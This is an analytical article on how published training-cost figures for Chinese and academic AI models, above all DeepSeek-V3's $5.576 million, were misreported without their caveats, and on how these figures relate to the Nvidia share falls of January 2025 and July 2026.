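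It is unclear what this tenth measures. In June, UBS put the training costs of Chinese models at less than 10% of those of leaders such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 智通财经's *瑞银：全球AI市场长期潜在市场空间有望超过10万亿美元 中国模型市场份额提升空间可观* (2026). By September, Xiong was referring to research and development costs, which "may be" below 10% at "some" Chinese developers, according to Zhang's *Chinese AI Models Are Winning on Efficiency, Not Subsidies, UBS Securities Says*. UBS had already used the same fraction for capital expenditure, estimating that big Chinese internet companies spent about a tenth as much as their American peers, according to Yicai's *China’s Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely*.

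These are three different costs. A final training run could cost a tenth as much because the model is sparse, while a research budget could be a tenth as large because the company runs fewer experiments or makes fewer products. Denain and Wu's earlier estimates illustrate the second case, with MiniMax and Z.ai each spending 3 to 4% as much on research compute in a year as OpenAI did in 2024. This is consistent with Xiong's claim about research and development, but the estimates measure spending, not efficiency.

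The American side of the comparison is also largely unknown, because the leading American companies do not publish their models' technical details. Xiong bases her estimates on public data and industry research. UBS believes that Chinese models typically activate at most 10% of their parameters for each token, and American ones 15 to 30%. If a Chinese model activated 5% and an American one 20%, and both had the same total number of parameters and were trained on the same number of tokens, the American model would need four times as much arithmetic. The rest of a tenfold cost gap would have to come from smaller models, fewer tokens, cheaper computing or less research.

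The models being compared may also differ in ability. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* shows that the computation used to train leading language models has been growing fivefold a year. A company that trains the most capable model of its time pays for that growth, while one that matches an older model benefits from the falling cost of a given ability. If that cost falls fourfold a year, a company that matches a model nine months later would pay 2.8 times less, even if both companies were equally efficient. A like-for-like estimate would have to correct for this, as Amodei tried to do for V3.

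### Training costs and prices

Xiong also estimates that Chinese developers charge 10 to 20% as much as their competitors for using their models. This price ratio is easy to confuse with the ratio of training costs because the two are so similar. The same is true of V3. Willison reported that from February 2025 DeepSeek would charge $0.27 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens, compared with $3 and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These prices made V3 11 to 14 times cheaper to use, but they don't show how the two models' training costs compared.

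The price of using a model has to cover the cost of generating replies, and it also depends on how much profit the company wants and what its competitors charge. When DeepSeek released R1, it charged $2.20 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, a reasoning model of similar ability. Epoch AI attributed most of this 27-fold difference to OpenAI's larger profit margin. Prices can also fall long after training has ended. Liu (2026) reported in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that OpenAI would cut the price of its model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, which did not change the amount it had spent on training Luna.

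Even the price per token can be a misleading guide to the cost of a task. According to 智通财经's *瑞银：中国AI实验室仍会持续加码算力 以支撑下一代更大规模模型训练* (2026), UBS acknowledged in September that leading foreign models partly make up for their higher prices by using fewer tokens and succeeding more often. If a model costs a tenth as much per token but needs three times as many tokens and succeeds half as often, each successful task costs 60% as much as with the more expensive model.

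## How the figure spread without its caveat, and later cases

DeepSeek said its $5.576 million figure for training V3 assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and excluded earlier research and experiments. Some commentators repeated the figure without either caveat on the day the report appeared. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many people also mistook the figure for the cost of R1.

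### From the technical report to the general press

On 26 December 2024, the day DeepSeek published its report, Willison called the training cost "by far the most interesting detail". He gave the GPU-hours and described the $5,576,000 as an estimate, but did not mention that it assumed a GPU rental price or that it excluded research costs. He concluded that it was "now possible to train a frontier-class model" for less than $6 million, which is true only for a developer who already has the training recipe and the data.

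Willison also quoted Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 405B in GPU-hours instead of dollars. This avoids the question of what the GPUs cost to rent, and it is a fair comparison of two final runs because neither total includes research. Karpathy also made his praise conditional on further tests of the model.

In early January 2025, Lambert warned readers in an essay on Interconnects against using the price of the last training run to judge what leading models cost, and said that "the cited numbers are not yet true". Lambert is a specialist and had read the report closely enough to count its authors, but his essay at first left out DeepSeek's own statement of the exclusion. After a reader pointed this out, he added DeepSeek's sentence and explained that he had mostly meant the public's reaction. He guessed that running DeepSeek for a year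 cost closer to $500 million, though he admitted that he knew little about business costs in China.

These writers all named the right model. The confusion with R1 came later, when a much larger audience heard of DeepSeek. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) traced posts about the company on that social network. After R1's release on 20 January, posts rose slightly among AI researchers, computer scientists and engineers. Groups further from the subject posted little until 27 January, when Nvidia's shares fell and news spread that DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US app store.

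The study also estimated how often outside events, rather than posts by people they followed, led users to start posting about DeepSeek. On 27 January this rate was 505 times its usual level among sociologists and anthropologists, but only 19 times among AI researchers. Most people outside the field therefore probably heard of DeepSeek through news about R1 and the stock market, a month after the report with the caveat came out. The study counts every post that contains the company's name, so it cannot show how many of them saw the cost figure. Huynh and colleagues repeat the usual confusion by describing R1 as a model that DeepSeek had reported to cost a small fraction of what its rivals cost to train. When R1 launched, DeepSeek had published a training cost only for V3.

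Many headlines left out the figure as well as the caveat. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) cites several from January. CNBC wrote of "China's cheaper AI model" on 27 January, and Nature of a "cheap, open AI model". Both descriptions could refer to the cost of training the model or the price of using it, and DeepSeek was cheap in both respects.

Academic writers dropped the conditions too. *LLMs4All*, a September 2025 review of language models, gives V3's cost as $5.6 million and calls this far more efficient than GPT-4, at $50 million to $100 million. Its passage on V3 doesn't mention that the figure assumes a GPU rental price and excludes earlier research. It then says R1 had "significantly lower training costs" than OpenAI's o1 but gives no figure for either model.

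The mistake about R1 persisted into 2026. On 24 April, Quartz's *DeepSeek is back with a new open-source AI model* said that DeepSeek had "disclosed that R1 was built for under $6 million", omitting all three conditions. By then DeepSeek had published a separate figure of $294,000 for R1. Adding that to V3's cost gives about $5.9 million, so Quartz's amount happens to be right for the final runs behind R1. But DeepSeek had not disclosed any such total when R1 unsettled the markets.

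### Who dropped the caveat

DeepSeek disclosed the exclusion in the text of its report, immediately after the sentence giving the $5.576 million figure, so anyone who took the number from there could have read the caveat too.

DeepSeek did, however, want readers to notice how little it had spent. The introduction to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes V3's costs as "economical" four times, and DeepSeek writes that it wants to "emphasize again" how low they were. The abstract says that V3 needed "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training" and doesn't mention experiments. A reader could easily take "full training" to mean everything that went into the model. Lambert saw recruitment as an obvious motive. AI companies usually attract staff by boasting about how many chips they have, but a Chinese company under export controls can boast about how much it does with few. He added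 that he would probably have done the same.

DeepSeek published no cost for R1 until September 2025, so journalists who wanted a figure for the model in the news had only V3's. That doesn't excuse reporting the $5.576 million as R1's cost, because the V3 report never presents it that way.

Investors and competitors made the missing caveat matter more. Investors compared DeepSeek's figure with the billions that American companies planned to spend on data centres, a comparison that required a development budget, which DeepSeek had not given. Competitors could have made a proper comparison possible by publishing the cost of their own final training runs, but Amodei gave only a rough range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only after DeepSeek's figure had become famous. Critics then spread SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion estimate for DeepSeek's servers just as carelessly.

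The people who repeated the number without the sentence that follows it bear most of the responsibility. DeepSeek bears less. It reported the cost accurately, but it promoted the figure heavily and did little to correct the confusion about R1.

### R1's $294,000

DeepSeek first gave a training cost for R1 in September 2025, when the journal Nature published an updated version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model. The supplementary material again assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

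| Work | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The hours match DeepSeek's description of the work. The company used 512 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. It also describes the 80 hours as "about 4 days", but four full days would be 96 hours and would add $16,000 to the cost.

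Both models started from V3's base model, whose cost the table leaves out. Pre-training and context extension for V3 took about 19 times as many GPU-hours as everything in the table. The table also counts only H800 hours, so it omits DeepSeek's preparatory experiments for R1 on a 30-billion-parameter model, which ran on A100s. But this accounting is broader than V3's in one respect, because it includes R1-Zero, a separate model that helped DeepSeek work out how to train R1. R1-Zero makes up more than two thirds of the total.

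The disclosure also weakens SemiAnalysis's argument that DeepSeek had kept R1's training computation secret to hide a larger fleet of chips. The published run needed only a quarter as many chips as V3's, though DeepSeek may still have used many more for experiments.

Some news reports handled the new figure well. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains that the $294,000 comes on top of about $6 million for the base model. But it says DeepSeek "spent" the $6 million, which was a notional rent for one run. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* also notes that the figure excludes V3, and says estimates for V3 range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

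The $294,000 and the earlier $5.576 million cover different stages of training, so they should be added together. Others treated the smaller figure as a correction to the larger one. One website republished a Reuters story on 18 September 2025 under the headline *DeepSeek's Hit AI Model Cost Much Less to Train than Reported*. heise online's *Deepseek-R1* likewise calls the cost "once again significantly lower than previous estimates".

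Jacobs's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* compares the $294,000 with Altman's statement that OpenAI had spent "much more" than $100 million. That makes R1 look at least 340 times cheaper. Adding the cost of V3's final run reduces the factor to 17, still without counting any research. Jacobs also wrote that DeepSeek trained R1 in 80 hours for $294,000, but those 80 hours account for only $82,000 of that amount.

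ITPro reported the disclosure under the headline "DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water on big tech's massive AI spending". The article mentions the additional $6 million for V3 but still treats the disclosure as a refutation of Amodei's projection that training a new model could eventually cost $100 billion. Amodei was talking about future frontier models, and the cost of adding reasoning to an existing model has little bearing on that projection.

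### MiniMax-M1's $534,700

MiniMax published a similar figure in June 2025. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), its paper on the reasoning model, reports that reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800s, at a rental cost of $534,700. That is 258,048 GPU-hours, at an implied rent of $2.07 per GPU-hour.

In the abstract, MiniMax clearly labels the $534,700 as the cost of reinforcement learning. Later in the paper, it calls the same three weeks "the complete training cycle", which a reader could misunderstand. Before those three weeks, MiniMax had built M1's base model, MiniMax-Text-01, trained it on another 7.5 trillion tokens, and then fine-tuned it on examples of long reasoning. The $534,700 does not include the cost of any of these steps.

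The rule of six gives a rough estimate of what the missing pre-training would cost. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, reports that MiniMax-Text-01 has 45.9 billion active parameters and was trained on 11.4 trillion tokens. At V3's training speed and $2 per GPU-hour, the original pre-training would have cost about $5.1 million and the extra 7.5 trillion tokens about $3.4 million. Reinforcement learning would account for roughly 6% of the three stages' combined cost, or less if MiniMax's chips ran more slowly than DeepSeek's.

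MiniMax also had to solve problems before the three-week run could succeed. Its software calculated slightly different values when the model generated answers than when it trained on them, which kept the model from improving. The company tested its new reinforcement learning method on a smaller model from Alibaba. The paper gives the cost of "a full RL run" but not of these tests or any failed attempts.

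### The $4.6 million attributed to Kimi K2 Thinking

On 6 November 2025 Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released the reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking. CNBC soon reported that the model had cost $4.6 million to train. Willison quoted the report, in which CNBC attributed the figure to "a source familiar with the matter" and said it had been unable to verify the figure.

The figure attracted attention despite its weak sourcing. The Star's *Why new model of China's Moonshot AI stirs 'DeepSeek moment' debate* (2025) reported on 12 November that the low cost had made the model even more popular. The United Nations University's web page on the model opens one section with the $4.6 million figure from CNBC's unnamed source. The section is headed "The 'Compute Moat' Is Evaporating", meaning that large computing budgets no longer protect companies from competitors.

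Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said in a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 11 November that the $4.6 million figure "is not an official number" (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*). He added that the cost was hard to quantify "because a major part is research and experiments". He gave no other figure and neither confirmed nor denied that one stage had cost that much.

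It isn't clear which model the number describes. K2 Thinking is a variant of Kimi K2, which Moonshot had released earlier, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* assigns the cost to "the Kimi K2 model". A rough calculation supports that reading. Lu and colleagues list K2 with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens of pre-training, and Moonshot said it used H800s. At V3's training speed and $2 per GPU-hour, pre-training K2 would cost $4.8 million, close to the reported amount.

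Neither Moonshot nor CNBC's source explained the calculation, so the match could be a coincidence. If it is not, the $4.6 million figure covers K2's pre-training but not the later work that made K2 Thinking a reasoning model.

### Reasoning models for less than $500

The lowest figures came from university researchers who fine-tuned existing models. NovaSky's *Sky-T1* (2025), a post published that January by a team at the University of California, Berkeley, was subtitled "Train your own O1 preview model within $450". O1-preview was OpenAI's first public reasoning model. According to the model's description, NovaSky's *Sky T1 32B Preview*, training took 19 hours on eight H100s, or 152 GPU-hours, so $450 implies a rent of about $3 per GPU-hour. The cloud companies Lambda Labs and Anyscale supported the project with computing, so this may also be a notional price.

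Campus Technology's *UC Berkeley Announces Sky-T1-32B Open Source AI Model* (2025) contrasted the "unprecedented cost" with the large budgets behind GPT-4 and o1. But NovaSky started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a finished model from Alibaba, and trained it on 17,000 examples of reasoning obtained from QwQ, another Alibaba model. The $450 does not include the cost of developing either model.

The benefit of the fine-tuning is also uncertain. NovaSky reported that fine-tuning raised the score on the MATH-500 problems from 76.2 to 82.4, slightly above o1-preview's 81.4. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists the same 82.4 for Sky-T1 but 84.0 for the original Qwen model and 85.5 for o1-preview. By those numbers, Sky-T1 was slightly worse on this test than the model it started from. But it scored clearly higher than either source's baseline on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics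 competition.

s1 was cheaper still. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on only 1,000 examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. That is about seven GPU-hours, or $14 at $2 an hour. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost at a few tens of dollars at typical cloud prices and correctly applies it to the fine-tuning alone. For comparison, the final run of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model, which is about the same size as Qwen's, took roughly 200,000 times as many GPU-hours.

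Most of the work went into preparing the 1,000 examples. The s1 team collected 59,029 questions and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and an answer for each. After removing faulty examples, they gave the questions to two Qwen models, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade the answers, and discarded every question that either model answered correctly. They then chose 1,000 of the remaining 24,496 questions, covering 50 subject areas and favouring questions with long reasoning.

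When the team instead picked examples at random, or by length or variety alone, the AIME score fell by about 30% on average. The seven GPU-hours don't include the computing for Gemini, Claude or the two Qwen models, or the tests of other selections.

### The stage with a price and the stages before it

| Model | Published figure | What it pays for | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | $294,000 | Training R1-Zero and R1, creating data | V3's base model, experiments on a smaller model |
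| MiniMax-M1 | $534,700 | One reinforcement learning run | MiniMax-Text-01, 7.5 trillion more tokens, fine-tuning |
| Sky-T1 | $450 | 19 hours of fine-tuning | Alibaba's Qwen model, reasoning examples from QwQ |
| s1 | About $14 at $2 an hour | 26 minutes of fine-tuning | Alibaba's Qwen model, Gemini's reasoning, selection of examples |

In at least three of the four cases, the published figure covers only the last stage or stages of training, which cost far less than the pre-training before them. The possible exception is Kimi K2 Thinking, whose $4.6 million may have been the cost of pre-training.

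The omission misleads in different ways depending on who paid for the earlier stages. DeepSeek and MiniMax had paid for their own base models, so the small figures understate what each company spent to obtain a reasoning model. Alibaba paid for Qwen and gave it away, so $450 is a realistic budget for another university with the same examples to repeat Sky-T1's fine-tuning, but not for a country or company that had to start without Qwen.

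V3's $5.576 million is the same kind of figure, although it includes pre-training and the stages in the table do not. R1's $294,000 adds little to the cost of V3's final run, which itself probably used only a minor part of DeepSeek's research compute.

Developers choose whether to publish training costs, and a company whose training was expensive has little reason to do so. The published figures therefore probably make training look cheaper than it usually is. Lu and colleagues compiled the specifications of 25 models and found a dollar total for a training run or stage in only three cases: V3, the reinforcement learning of MiniMax-M1, and Olmo 3.1. They warn that published costs often cover only the "final run".

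### DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 with a technical report, but news coverage focused on its chips, benchmark scores and prices. *DeepSeek V4* (2026), a detailed review in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, gives no training cost for V4. Quartz gives none either, and instead repeats the old "under $6 million" figure for R1.

The larger version of V4 uses 49 billion parameters for each token and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, which requires nearly three times as much arithmetic as V3's pre-training. At V3's training speed and $2 per GPU-hour, these public figures give a rough cost estimate of $15 million. The real speed may have been quite different, because V4 has a new design and reports disagree on how far DeepSeek used Huawei's chips to train it.

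A final-run figure would again omit a good deal of spending. ChinaTalk cites the Chinese news site 36Kr, whose sources described a "relatively serious" training failure at DeepSeek in mid-2025. The sources also said DeepSeek sought outside money to train larger models and keep its researchers. Nobody has published the cost of the failed run.

Moonshot disclosed even less about Kimi K3, which it launched in July 2026. Its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), promised more details about training in a technical report. Moonshot published the report with the model's parameters on 27 July, according to Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026). But Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* notes that Moonshot did not disclose the number or type of chips for the main pre-training, the number of tokens, or the GPU-hours.

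Without the number of training tokens, outsiders can estimate only K3's cost per token. K3 uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, so every trillion tokens would cost about $1 million at V3's training speed and $2 per GPU-hour. Pre-training would cost about $16 million if K3 used as many tokens as K2, and $32 million if it used as many as V4. Wallstreetcn also mentions a nearly 2.5-fold gain in training efficiency, but outsiders can't calculate a cost from it because the starting point is secret.

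Claims that K3 was cheap appeared despite the lack of a figure. On 24 July the technology publication DIGITIMES said in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3* (2026) that the model was comparable to leading ones on several tasks "at only a fraction of the cost", without specifying which cost. If it meant the price of using K3, the evidence is mixed. Fortune (2026) reported that K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, compared with $0.87 for DeepSeek V4, and called it expensive by Chinese standards. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which compares the launches of R1 and K3, concludes that Moonshot did not price K3 "as a discount substitute" for leading models.

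## The stock market falls of January 2025 and July 2026

On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia's share price fell 17%, from $142.62 to $118.42. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's US$589 billion DeepSeek rout is largest in market history* put the loss in market value at $589 billion. The previous one-day record for any company was Nvidia's loss of $279 billion in September 2024. Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, give a figure of $593 billion and list the day's other large falls.

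| Company | Business | Change on 27 January |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv | Data-centre equipment | −29.9% |
| Vistra | Electricity | −28.3% |
| Constellation Energy | Electricity | −20.8% |
| Marvell | Chips | −19.1% |
| Broadcom | Chips | −17.4% |
| Oracle | Cloud computing and software | −13.8% |
| Alphabet (Google) | Internet services, AI models | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | Software, cloud computing | −2.1% |

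Chip, power and infrastructure companies with a stake in AI together lost more than $1 trillion, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025). But the Milwaukee Independent reported that most American shares gained and the Dow Jones Industrial Average rose 0.7%. Apple closed 3.3% higher, according to Morningstar's *AI stock rout*.

### From a cheap training run to a lower share price

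Brian Jacobsen, chief economist at Annex Wealth Management, told Reuters that DeepSeek's success "could mean less demand for chips", as well as less need for new power plants and large data centres. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. DeepSeek trained a model about as good as the leading American ones for less than $6 million.
2. AI companies can therefore develop such models with far fewer chips than they have been buying.
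3. They will cut their orders.
4. Nvidia will earn less than investors had expected.
5. A share's value depends on the company's expected earnings, so Nvidia's shares are worth less today.

The argument that DeepSeek's model reduces the need for chips depends on the $5.576 million figure, or something like it. A Chinese model as good as OpenAI's would be bad news for OpenAI, but its quality alone would not mean lower chip sales, since DeepSeek also trains on Nvidia chips.

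DeepSeek's figure is too narrow for this purpose because it covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Methods that make the final run cheaper can also make experiments cheaper, but DeepSeek's figure doesn't show by how much.

The argument also assumes that companies would save the money instead of training better models. Analysts at the investment bank Cantor disputed this the same day, predicting that progress would lead to "the AI industry wanting more compute, not less", as NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* reported.

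Some coverage made the saving look even larger. Fortune (2025) wrote that DeepSeek had used "orders of magnitude less processing power" than American companies typically do, citing the cluster of 100,000 H100s owned by Elon Musk's xAI. But the size of a cluster is a poor measure of what one model needs. Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as many GPU-hours to train as V3. Fortune also described R1 as small enough to run on a laptop, which was true only of the much smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. Investors who believed this would have expected companies to need fewer chips to serve models to users, as well as to train them.

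High valuations made the fall larger. Nvidia's share price had risen 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024, about ninefold in two years, and stood at 56 times the company's earnings. The simplest valuation formula shows why this matters:

price ÷ earnings = 1 ÷ (required return − growth rate)

The formula assumes that earnings grow at a steady rate forever and that shareholders receive all of them, so it is only an illustration for Nvidia. At a price of 56 times earnings, the required return exceeds the growth rate by 1.79 percentage points. At a price 17% lower, the difference is 2.15 points. A cut of less than 0.4 points in the expected growth rate would therefore have justified the whole fall. The same cut would lower the price of a company valued at 15 times earnings by only about 5%.

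### Why the shares fell on that day

V3's cost had been public since 26 December. Carew and colleagues report that Nvidia's shares were down 11.8% for the year after the fall, so they had gained about 6% between New Year and the Friday before it. R1's release on 20 January did not cause an immediate slump either. On 22 January, AI shares rallied after President Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure. Two days later, Meta's shares reached a record high when the company raised its planned capital expenditure by about half, to as much as $65 billion.

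Investors are supposed to react quickly to public information, so a month-old number should not have moved prices unless something had made it more important or better known. R1 made it more important by performing about as well as OpenAI's o1, since a low training cost matters much more to Nvidia's customers if the method can produce a leading model. In *Nvidia*, an analysis for Morningstar, Colello (2025) attributed the selloff to R1's better-than-expected performance.

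DeepSeek also said R1 was 20 to 50 times cheaper to use than o1, depending on the task. Investors could take this as a sign that AI services would need fewer chips, even if they had never heard of V3's training cost.

The app made DeepSeek better known. Zhao (*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, 2025) found that American Google searches for DeepSeek jumped when R1 came out, climbed all week and peaked on 28 January. The app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's US store on Sunday 26 January, so Monday was the first day investors could respond by trading shares in New York.

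An essay arguing that Nvidia was overvalued spread during the same weekend. According to Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*, Jeffrey Emanuel, a blogger in Brooklyn, published 12,000 words on 24 January about why investors should bet against the company. The essay had only 35 readers the next day. Then two well-known technology investors shared it with their 1.8 million and 2.6 million followers on X. DeepSeek was only one of several threats to Nvidia that Emanuel described. Willison (2025), in *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia*, lists the Nvidia advantages that the essay examined, including its programming software and fast connections between chips.

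The heaviest losses were in chips, power and data-centre equipment, which suggests that investors' main worry was that AI would need less computing. Investors who mainly expected rival chip makers to take Nvidia's customers would have had no reason to sell Vistra or Constellation, because data centres need electricity whoever makes the chips. If they had mainly expected Chinese models to replace American ones, Microsoft and Alphabet should have been among the biggest losers.

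That belief could have come from V3's training cost, R1's low price or both, and share prices don't show which. Many of the same companies had also risen steeply beforehand, so investors who wanted to take profits would have sold them too. The $5.576 million figure helps explain why chip and power shares fell the most, but not why they fell when they did. Any estimate of how much of the $589 billion loss it caused would be a guess.

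### What event studies found

Economists try to separate the effect of news from general market movements with event studies. They first estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then calculate how far it departed from that pattern around the event:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here *a* and *b* come from the share's past behaviour. Zhao used a version that also adjusts for a company's size and the ratio of its market value to its book value, then added up the abnormal returns for the six trading days from 21 to 28 January.

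AI developers and hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6%. The group consists of seven large technology companies, including Nvidia, and all American companies in the computer and electronic equipment industries. Many of these companies have little to do with AI, which helps explain why the average loss was so much smaller than Nvidia's. Companies in the group that had discussed generative AI with investors before R1's release did worse than the others.

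Zhao's main result is that, among companies that use AI rather than supply it, those that had discussed generative AI in earlier calls with investors gained 1.2% relative to those that had not. For the 733 companies concerned, this amounts to about $200 billion, a third of what Nvidia lost in one day. The training cost cannot explain this gain directly, because a company that downloads a free model isn't affected by what the developer paid to train it.

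Donald Trump also took office on 20 January, and investors were discussing his tariff plans. Zhao therefore repeated the test with companies that had talked about tariffs or the election instead of AI, and found no significant effect. This supports the result for users of AI, but Zhao did not report the same check for suppliers. The paper is a preliminary draft by a doctoral student.

*Silicon Disruption* (2025) also finds a significant negative reaction among American semiconductor shares, and a stronger one among specialised AI companies than among larger ones. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) examined the 15 trading days before and after each of 47 model releases. American technology companies closely tied to AI may have had lower returns around the release of models that anyone can download, but Björkegren considers these results too noisy for much confidence.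 The windows for V3 and R1 would also overlap, because the two models came out 25 days apart.

Choosing the date is also difficult. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists R1 twice among its events, for the release on 20 January and for its "market recognition" on 27 January. In that study, shares with high exposure to AI generally did better than others around the releases, so the reaction to R1 was unusual. But researchers who choose 27 January because shares fell that day are certain to find a fall, and that does not show which news caused it.

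### The comparison with Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 is a useful comparison because it coincided with another fall in technology shares but did not include a training cost figure. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026), Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, measured price changes from the close on the first day of each window to the close on the last.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
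|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Philadelphia chip index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies' shares fell most. Taboga concludes that investors treated R1 as news about how much computing AI requires, and K3 as news that one more company could supply a leading model at the usual price. K3 was somewhat cheaper to use than its closest rivals, but R1 had undercut its rivals by much more. Running a standard set of tests cost $2,437 with K3 and $3,443 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but only $640 with xAI's slightly weaker Grok 4.5.

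On this account, K3 mainly threatened companies that sold similar models and little else. Alibaba and Tencent also develop models, but they have cloud services and large customer bases too, and their shares hardly moved. Taboga argues that freely available models shift profits from one part of the AI industry to another rather than eliminating them.

The two windows are not quite equivalent, because the one for R1 includes only one trading day (25 and 26 January were a weekend) and the one for K3 includes two. Taboga also calls the boundaries "somewhat arbitrary" and does not adjust the returns for other news. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods, and in July 2026 chip shares were already falling and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Taboga warns that the falls are not even upper limits on either model's effect, since other news may have pushed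 prices up as well as down.

Reports from the time confirm that K3 only partly explains the selloff. Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, notes that chip stocks had begun falling before the launch. Leon and Stamm, in *US stocks plunge as concerns of 'DeepSeek 2.0' hit chipmakers*, list worries about returns on AI spending, new memory-chip factories in China and investors' heavy use of borrowed money in South Korea. They also report that the Philadelphia chip index entered a bear market on 17 July, meaning it had fallen at least 20% from its peak. Only 5.8% of that came during Taboga's window. Investors were still selling at the end of the month, when the Nasdaq 100 was 9.5% below its June record, according to Axios' *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks* (2026).

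Even the 35.1% fall in Zhipu's shares was not entirely a reaction to K3. Huxiu's *智谱AI两个交易日跌超3000亿港元，Kimi K3发布打破估值逻辑* (2026) reports a fall of 28.5% on 17 July, so the shares must have lost about 9% on 16 July, before Moonshot released K3 in the early hours of 17 July, Beijing time. Huxiu calls K3 only the trigger. Early shareholders had just become free to sell, and Zhipu had just raised HK$31 billion by issuing new shares. After another 19.6% fall on 20 July, the company was still worth about 53 times its annual recurring revenue, compared with 34 times for OpenAI.

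The gap between Nvidia's two falls, about 12 percentage points, is not a reliable measure of the effect of DeepSeek's cheap training run. Investors in July 2026 knew that Nvidia had recovered from the first shock, and they had already been selling chip shares for weeks. It is also unclear whether they saw K3 as a different kind of news. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal article, says investors again worried that cheaper Chinese models would reduce demand for expensive chips. Still, the comparison shows that investors could have this worry without a training-cost figure.

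### Nvidia's recovery

Nvidia regained part of its loss the next day. In January 2026, Reinicke's *Nvidia's rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later* reported that its shares had risen 58% since the fall. Measured from the closing price on 27 January 2025, that put them about 31% above their level before the fall. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode a "massive overreaction". By January 2026, technology companies had increased their spending on data centres instead of cutting it.

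A recovery does not prove investors had been wrong to sell. Suppose they thought a share would be worth $143 if demand for chips grew as expected and $70 if cheap training reduced it. A price of $118 would then mean they saw about a one-in-three chance of the lower value. Even if those odds were right, the price would return to $143 about two times out of three. The later price also reflected information nobody had in January 2025, such as the AI investments companies announced afterwards.

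The reasons people gave at the time are easier to judge. Taking $5.576 million as the full cost of developing DeepSeek's V3 was a mistake, whatever happened to Nvidia's shares later. Some people who correctly predicted a recovery also reasoned badly. Daniel Morgan, a portfolio manager at Synovus Trust, which owned almost a million Nvidia shares, called the fall an overreaction, partly because he thought DeepSeek's model was for phones and PCs rather than data centres. But DeepSeek's smallest installation for generating V3's replies uses 320 data-centre chips.

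The recovery also does not prove that the price before the fall was right. According to Barchart, the finance professor Aswath Damodaran thought DeepSeek had "changed the AI story" by splitting the market into cheap, interchangeable products and premium ones, and he valued Nvidia below its market price even after the fall. Colello kept his estimate of Nvidia's fair value at $130 a share. By that estimate, the shares were about 10% too expensive on the Friday and 9% too cheap on the Monday.

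## Claims about chip demand and the advantage of large computing budgets

DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure led people to make two separate claims about computing. Investors who sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 feared that the world would need fewer AI chips. Others concluded that leading companies had lost their "compute moat", the protection that large computing budgets give them.

Either claim could be true without the other. If cheap training let a hundred new companies build good models, the leading companies would lose their advantage while chip sales rose. If the cheaper methods were available only to the leading companies, and they had no use for the chips they saved, chip sales would fall but those companies would keep their advantage.

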